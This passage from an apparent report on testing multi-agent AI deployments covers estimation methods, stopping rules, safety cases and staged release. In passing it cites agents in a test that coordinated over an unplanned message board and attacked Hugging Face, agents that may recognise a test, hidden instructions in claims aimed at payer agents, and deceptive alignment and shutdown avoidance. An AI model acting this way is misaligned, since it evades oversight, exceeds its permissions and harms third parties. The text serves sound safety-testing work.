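An experiment by Anthropic shows how much the search method can matter. Forty-five agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code that Anthropic assigned it.

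With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinated group found 266. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the core code, and the independent agents were only allowed to search the core code. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number per token. Unlike the fuzzers, the group kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. This may be because its agents built tools, specialised and moved to wherever they expected vulnerabilities to be easiest to find. The rate might have fallen if the group had run longer.

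Only 12 vulnerabilities were common to both searches. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Anthropic didn't apply this method to its results, but they make a useful illustration:

1. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities, presumably all in the core code.
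2. The coordinated group found about 133 in the core code, which is half of 266.
3. The group found 12 of the independent agents' 21, or 57%.
4. If it found 57% of all the vulnerabilities there, the total is 133/0.57, or 21 × 133/12 ≈ 230.

The two searches together found 21 + 133 − 12 = 142 failure modes, so if the total is about 230, about 90 remain unseen. Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone could move the estimate of 230 by about 70 in either direction.

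The larger problem is the assumption that finding a vulnerability in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. Two invented cases, each with 200 vulnerabilities, show how this can go wrong:

| Case | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots: each search finds 80% of the same 100 easy ones and 10% of the rest | 90 | 65 | 125 |
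| Different habits: each search finds 80% of a different 100 and 10% of the rest | 90 | 16 | about 506 |

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, because both searches find the same easy cases and the large overlap suggests that little is left. This is a serious concern for Anthropic's two searches, which used the same model. Mixing models would help, but probably not enough. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

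Differences in where the two searches looked make the estimate too high. Anthropic's independent agents had to stay in their assigned places, while the group chose where to search, so the overlap may be small even for vulnerabilities that either search could have found. The two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which was larger, so 230 shouldn't be read as a minimum or a maximum.

The same calculation applies to the earlier example of two searchers that find 35 failure modes between them. One finds 30, the other finds 25, and 20 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 30 × 25/20 = 37.5, which leaves two or three unseen. If both searchers run on the same model, the tester should assume that more are missing.

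### Forecasting rare behaviours

The rule of three uses only whether a failure happened. A tester can learn more from how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict what a single language model would do when it received far more queries than they had tested. Most of them work at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

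1. Name the behaviour and collect a sample of queries, for example 1,000.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. This can be very small but above zero even if one attempt would show nothing.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a trend to how the highest value rises with the number of queries.
4. Extend the trend to the number of queries expected in deployment.

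If the tester plots −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of queries, where p is the probability that the riskiest query produces the behaviour, the trend is a straight line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in a thousand. Then −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 produces the behaviour in about 3% of attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 in about 18%.

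Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions in which the model could seek power or avoid shutdown. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across a wider range of sample sizes and models. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query.

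A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, but developers can often use it to judge whether to expect a problem. The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and many real deployments are much larger. The test and simulated deployment also drew their queries from the same source, whereas real users may change their behaviour. Above all, the tester must name the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate the rate of a known failure but can't reveal an unanticipated one.

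Researchers have since proposed alternatives to the 2025 method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that harmful answers become more likely, sampling from the altered version, and correcting for the change. This approach can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites several other approaches and notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when events are rare. None of this work tests the 2025 method, and nobody seems to have published an independent check of that method's forecasts against a real deployment.

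Using the method on groups of agents would be expensive. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a particular answer in one pass through the model. A group's behaviour depends on thousands of steps, so a tester would have to repeat each scenario many times. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost $3.6 million at $36 per run.

### When future runs differ from past ones

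Every method here assumes that future runs will resemble past ones in some respect. Exploratory testing breaks this assumption because the tester chooses each run in response to earlier ones. Suppose the purchasing firm investigates one of the five failure modes it has seen only once by doing three similar runs, and the failure recurs in all three. That leaves four modes seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls from 1.25% to 4/403, or about 1%, even though the firm has learned nothing about the failures it hasn't seen.

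A search that favours unusual configurations can have the opposite effect by producing many failures that appear only once. In Böhme's example of such a search, a fuzzer had run 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted its inputs to what it had found. A tester can avoid both distortions by setting aside some runs, choosing their configurations at random from those she expects in deployment, and calculating the estimates from these runs alone.

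Changes to the system are harder to allow for. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell telephone switches in the US had reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime per year until the AT&T failure of January 1990. The nine hours of disruption that day equalled 180 years of allowed downtime. The years of good service were evidence about the old software but provided little evidence about the update that caused the failure. A new model can change how a whole group of agents behaves, so the firm should count its 400 runs as evidence about the model it tested and start a new count after a major upgrade.

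Runs can also influence one another. The rule of three treats 400 runs as 400 separate chances to see a failure. If the agents were exchanging messages within 20 clusters of 20 runs, and all the runs in a cluster behaved alike, the firm would have only 20 separate chances. The upper bound would be about 14% instead of 0.75%. The supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face show that runs can influence one another without the tester's knowledge.

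Growth in the number of agents is the most serious problem for these methods, because repeating runs does not correct for it. The server that can handle ten agents will reject no requests, no matter how many times it is run with ten. The Good-Turing and Chao2 estimates will therefore not reflect the risk of rejected requests, and the rule of three's upper bound on the rejection rate will approach zero as runs accumulate. These results will be correct for ten agents, but they do not predict what happens with 16.

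Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues don't solve this problem either. They extrapolate to more queries, each of which the model answers separately. This is comparable to running more groups of ten agents, but putting a million agents in one group creates a different system.

A tester can at least calculate separate estimates for each group size. For example, she might do 200 runs with five agents and 200 with ten. If one failure mode appears exactly once in the five-agent runs and six do in the ten-agent runs, the discovery probabilities are 0.5% and 3%, which suggests that larger groups have more unseen failure modes. Even equal probabilities would give her no information about a group of 20 if a critical size lay between 10 and 20.

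## Deciding when to stop searching

No search for failures in a group of agents can be complete, because even if a firm fixes the number of agents, their models and their tools, someone can still send them a message that nobody has sent before. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible failures of language-model agents at design time, and that testing alone therefore can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need.

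A tester can still ask whether she has searched enough for a specific deployment. Arup, for example, made the Millennium Bridge stable for two people per square metre, not for any possible crowd. For a multi-agent system, the tester would specify the number of agents, the version of each model, the tools and permissions, the kind of work and how long the agents will run. This is close to the external validity that Schmidt Sciences asks of test environments.

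Suppose a motor insurer is about to run 50 agents from three suppliers. Twenty readers extract facts from claims, 20 assessors estimate the damage, and ten payers send the money. All 50 use the same claims database. A one-hour test run with all of them costs $600 at the earlier hypothetical price of $12 per agent-hour. The insurer could use any of four rules to decide when to stop testing.

### Coverage

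Under a coverage rule, the tester lists the factors that could vary and stops when she has tried enough combinations of them. She can save a great deal of work with a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors appears at least once. (Stronger arrays do the same for any three factors, or more.)

NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four factors that have two values each. There are 16 possible configurations, but five are enough to cover every pair. For the insurer, they might look like this:

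| Run | Busy day | Slow database | Long memory | Claims with photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In any two columns, all four combinations of yes and no appear somewhere.

The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each, such as 10, 25 or 50 agents, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations, which would cost the insurer over $35 million to run once each. But there are only 405 pairs of values to cover, nine for each of the 45 pairs of factors. Each run covers 45 of them, so nine runs would be enough if no pair appeared twice. With ten factors some repetition is unavoidable. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the smallest possible number of runs, which would cost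 the insurer $8,400.

Running each configuration once works only if a failure always occurs when its conditions are present. To catch a failure that occurs in 10% of runs, the tester again needs 29 runs of each configuration, or 406 runs for all 14, at a total cost of $243,600.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Testing pairs makes sense if most failures depend on one or two factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure depended on more than six conditions, and most depended on far fewer. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected the faults behind 97% of the 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to judge. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions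 triggered more than 70% of the documented failures.

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors, but notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. For the insurer's ten factors, covering every combination of six would take at least 3⁶ = 729 configurations. Running each one 29 times would take over 21,000 runs and cost almost $13 million.

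One example suggests that the rule may hold for agents. *FLARE* describes a video-making system in which the director agent had to speak twice in a row to finish the job. The system's settings didn't let any agent do so, and the director got stuck in a loop. The director's role and this setting were enough to cause the failure, so a test of every role with every communication setting would have exposed it.

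However, Kuhn and colleagues warn that the approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and agents depend heavily on them. One system they discuss, a distant precursor of today's agents, planned spacecraft operations without human help. Testing all pairs in that system found over 80% of two kinds of planning bug, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. For deep learning, *TestifAI* (2026) treats the idea that few factors interact as an assumption of the method. Nobody seems to have measured how many factors must interact to cause failures in groups of language-model agents.

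The count also depends on how the tester defines a factor. If each agent is a factor that can be on or off, it takes 11 factors to overload the server that can handle ten agents, well beyond the six in the interaction rule. If the number of agents is a single factor, it takes one. A tester who hasn't thought of group size as a factor could cover every pair of settings without ever overloading the server.

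The tester also has to include the right values. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 because it reused software written for Ariane 4 but flew at a higher horizontal velocity. A covering array based on Ariane 4's range of speeds would have missed the failure.

A high coverage percentage is also weak evidence that no serious failure remains. *FLARE* covered 96.9% of the interactions between agents in 16 applications, but it worked out the possible interactions from each application's code. The total wouldn't include an unplanned message board like the one OpenAI's agents used before attacking Hugging Face. Coverage is still a good minimum for the insurer, because it takes little effort to measure and exposes obvious gaps.

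### Discovery rate

The insurer could instead stop when new failure modes become rare. Suppose its testers start by running the agents on a random selection of past claims:

| Runs | Method | New failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Past claims | 9 |
| 101–200 | Past claims | 3 |
| 201–300 | Past claims | 0 |
| 301–350 | People posing as dishonest claimants | 5 |

After 300 runs using past claims, the discovery curve is flat, and a rule such as "stop after 100 runs with nothing new" would end the search. But the next 50 runs, which use a different method, find five more failure modes in the unchanged system. The past claims had stopped revealing new failures, partly because none of them were written to manipulate an AI agent.

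A Good-Turing estimate from the first 300 runs would have missed them too. The best way to check a flat curve is to change the method. The insurer could use different searchers, restart the agents with old memories, or cut the connection to the database. In Anthropic's search for security vulnerabilities, two ways of organising the agents found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, which suggests that a change of method can reveal much that the first method missed.

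A better rule might be to stop when three very different methods have each gone 50 runs without finding a serious new failure mode. The insurer should choose the methods before testing starts. Otherwise, a team with a deadline will be tempted to keep using the method that has stopped finding problems. Even after 50 runs without a discovery, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a method could still have an almost 6% chance of making one on each run, or about one discovery every 17 runs on average.

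### Value

Another approach is to treat each run as a purchase and stop when it costs more than the harm it would probably prevent. For any failure that may remain, the value of the next run is

(chance that the failure exists) × (chance that the run reveals it) × (loss if nobody finds it).

The tester adds this up over all the failures she can think of. Suppose the insurer expects ten minor failures to remain and worries about one severe one, in which criminals discover a wording that makes the payers accept forged claims:

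| Failure | Chance it exists | Chance the next run reveals it | Loss if missed | Value of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minor failures | 100% | 1% each | $2,000 each | $200 |
| Forged claims | 10% | 0.1% | $25 million | $2,500 |

The next run is worth $2,700 and costs $600, so the insurer should continue testing. But 93% of that value comes from a failure that the insurer thinks has only a 10% chance of existing. If the insurer put that chance at 1%, the next run would be worth only $450, and the insurer should stop immediately.

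Nobody can measure that chance directly, and runs without the failure lower the estimate slowly. If the insurer starts with an estimate of 10%, it needs about 1,500 such runs, costing $900,000 in total, before another run is worth less than the $600 it costs.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that further testing may be a poor way to reduce the risk. Suppose the insurer adds a rule, outside the agents' control, that halts all payments once unusual claims have cost $250,000. The severe failure can then cost at most about a hundredth as much. The next run is worth $225 in total, so the insurer can stop searching. This assumes the rule works, so the testers should spend some of the money they save trying to get around it.

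*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a related goal from computer security, that of making a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. If a forged claim brings in $2,000 and takes a month of skilled work, few criminals will bother, unless the same trick works on a hundred claims. This reasoning doesn't help with accidents, because they happen without anyone spending money or effort to cause them.

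An insurer that counts only its own losses will also stop testing too early if customers bear part of the harm. Safety engineers often use a stricter standard, under which firms must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have interpreted this to mean that a firm must act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the insurer took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, it would keep testing until the next run was worth less than $200.

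### Argument

The insurer may also stop when it can argue convincingly that the deployment is safe enough. Such an argument is called a safety case, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) it applies to a given context, which here is 50 agents handling motor claims. The results of the other three rules can all serve as evidence.

A good safety case also includes the reasons to doubt it. Safety engineers call these defeaters, which *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) defines as arguments or evidence that undermine the claims in the case. The insurer's list might include:

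| Reason for doubt | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier may change its model without notice | The contract fixes the version, and software checks it every hour | Closed |
| A claim may contain hidden instructions to the payers | Payments can go only to the account named on the policy | Closed |
| Agents may start helper agents, so that more than 50 run at once | The database accepts only 50 connections | Open until someone tests whether helpers can share a connection |
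| The agents may have recognised that they were in a test | A pilot with real claims will provide a comparison | Open |

The insurer would stop searching once it had answered every serious doubt to the satisfaction of someone who doesn't gain from the launch. An unanswered doubt need not block the launch if its consequences are small.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case that lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument. The case's developers looked for them by trying to make the argument logically valid, by reviewing the defeaters in an earlier case from Google DeepMind, by brainstorming as a group, and while drafting. Some remain open, including one about a rule that restricts agent use by the safety and cybersecurity teams, since forbidden use might go undetected. The developers rate this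 defeater as moderate and suggest monitoring as a possible remedy.

They also point out that many of the doubts would defeat an argument that the system is incapable of causing the harm, but are less serious in a case that relies on controls. This matters for groups of agents, whose combined abilities are hard to measure. The insurer could more easily defend the claim that the payers can send money only to known accounts than the claim that the agents would never think of fraud.

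Published safety cases mostly concern single models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* works through a safety case covering dangerous weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. There seems to be no complete public safety case for a large group of agents.

The main objection is that a safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add that engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and that relying on them for AI may create a false sense of safety.

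This has also happened with a mature system. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and many had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A list of doubts is therefore useful only if someone has the authority to delay the launch over them.

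### Releasing in stages

With these invented numbers, the insurer would stop after 406 runs under the coverage rule and after about 1,500 under the value rule without a limit on payments. It can't learn from any of the rules how the agents will behave with real customers, but it can find out by continuing the search during a gradual release, starting with few agents and small sums.

Suppose each agent handles 40 claims a day, and the insurer wants 3,000 claims without a serious failure before it adds more agents. By the rule of three, meeting that target would put the serious failure rate below about one in 1,000 for the current number of agents.

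| Agents | Claims per day | Days to reach 3,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 15 |
| 10 | 400 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 1.5 |

The count has to restart at each size, because a clean record with five agents doesn't show how 25 will behave. The insurer should also set a minimum time for each stage, such as two weeks. With 50 agents, the insurer would reach 3,000 claims in a day and a half, too soon to see errors that build up in the agents' memories.

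Software outside the agents should enforce the limit on their number. The insurer should also decide beforehand which changes will trigger new tests:

- a supplier changes a model or its instructions
- the agents gain a tool, a permission or access to new data
- the number or mix of agents changes, including agents outside the firm, for instance when customers start using their own agents to file claims
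- monitoring reveals a failure mode that was not on the list.

If each of the three suppliers updates its model every two months, the insurer faces 18 updates a year. Repeating all 406 runs each time would cost about $4.4 million a year, while running each of the 14 configurations once per update would cost about $151,000. The insurer could also replay every failure it has already found after each update, and save the full set of tests for major upgrades.

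The insurer can do this only if its suppliers tell it about updates. If the suppliers can change their agents whenever they like, the insurer doesn't have what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, even though all 50 agents work for it. The contracts should therefore require notice of updates and give the insurer the right to refuse or delay them.

### Comparison with drug surveillance

Drug regulators also continue searching for problems after approval, because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. In August 1998, the US approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials. Five of them had developed a dangerous blockage in which the bowel folds into itself, but that was too few cases to rule out chance. After approval, doctors reported more cases. Health officials suspended the vaccine's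 use in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. Trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

The insurer has some advantages over a vaccine manufacturer. It can stop all 50 agents within seconds, and it can log every action they take, whereas doctors report only some side effects.

But the comparison makes staged release look more reliable than it is. Vaccinating more infants mostly reveals a risk that was already there, because one infant's reaction doesn't cause another's, whereas adding agents can create new risks. A vaccine also stays the same unless its manufacturer applies to change it, while a supplier may replace a model every few months.

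Staged release also can't prevent harm that occurs before release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from agents in a test. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, with much less outside scrutiny.

### What laws and standards require

As of late 2026, the main standards and the EU's rules call for firms to justify their decisions but don't specify how much testing of agent groups is enough. Under general standards such as ISO 31000, a firm sets criteria for acceptable risk, compares its findings with them and reduces the risk further if necessary. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose models.

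The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to set thresholds for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also give their reasons for going ahead. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' thresholds often lack such margins.

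The code is voluntary and applies to developers of the most capable models, so it would cover at most some of the insurer's suppliers. The EU's AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, that will require tests against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. These rules have not yet taken effect, and they largely let the firm choose suitable thresholds.

### Whether testing is ever enough

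Microsoft's red team, which had tested over 100 AI products by October 2024, says the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete" because people make mistakes, well-funded attackers can usually find a way in, and the rules a system should follow change over time. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated cycles of attack and repair until the system withstands a wide range of attacks, and warn that repairs can introduce new risks.

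This argument means that the insurer should keep paying testers after launch. It doesn't justify testing forever before launch, since Microsoft still releases products. But it gives no way to decide when to launch, and a careless firm could use it to excuse launching after ten runs.

A measurable threshold would make such excuses harder. Ziosi and colleagues point to aviation, where the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They argue that consistent thresholds would help outsiders understand and compare developers' decisions. A threshold that the insurer publishes before testing is also harder to relax as launch approaches.

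Thresholds work well for failures that are common enough to count, such as paying the wrong amount. No practical test could show whether a system meets a threshold for very rare disasters, and a threshold set for a known failure doesn't cover failures that nobody has anticipated. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, which addresses how much testing is enough, calls even the evidence on ordinary software "certainly not conclusive".

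A stricter policy would cap the number of agents in use at the largest number already tested together. The insurer could comply easily, since a run with all 50 costs $600. This policy deals directly with critical sizes, which the other approaches can miss, and an inspector could check compliance by counting agents. It would be a sensible default for a group that one organisation controls, if the tests used the same models and connections as the deployment.

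Limiting a deployment to the size that was tested becomes much harder when agents from many organisations meet. Schmidt Sciences is concerned with a world of millions of interacting agents, and at $12 per agent-hour, a one-hour test with a million agents would cost $12 million. No single firm could keep the total within the tested size by limiting its own agents. If 1,000 insurers each ran 50 agents that used the same repair-booking service, 50,000 agents would share the service even though every insurer stayed within its tested size.
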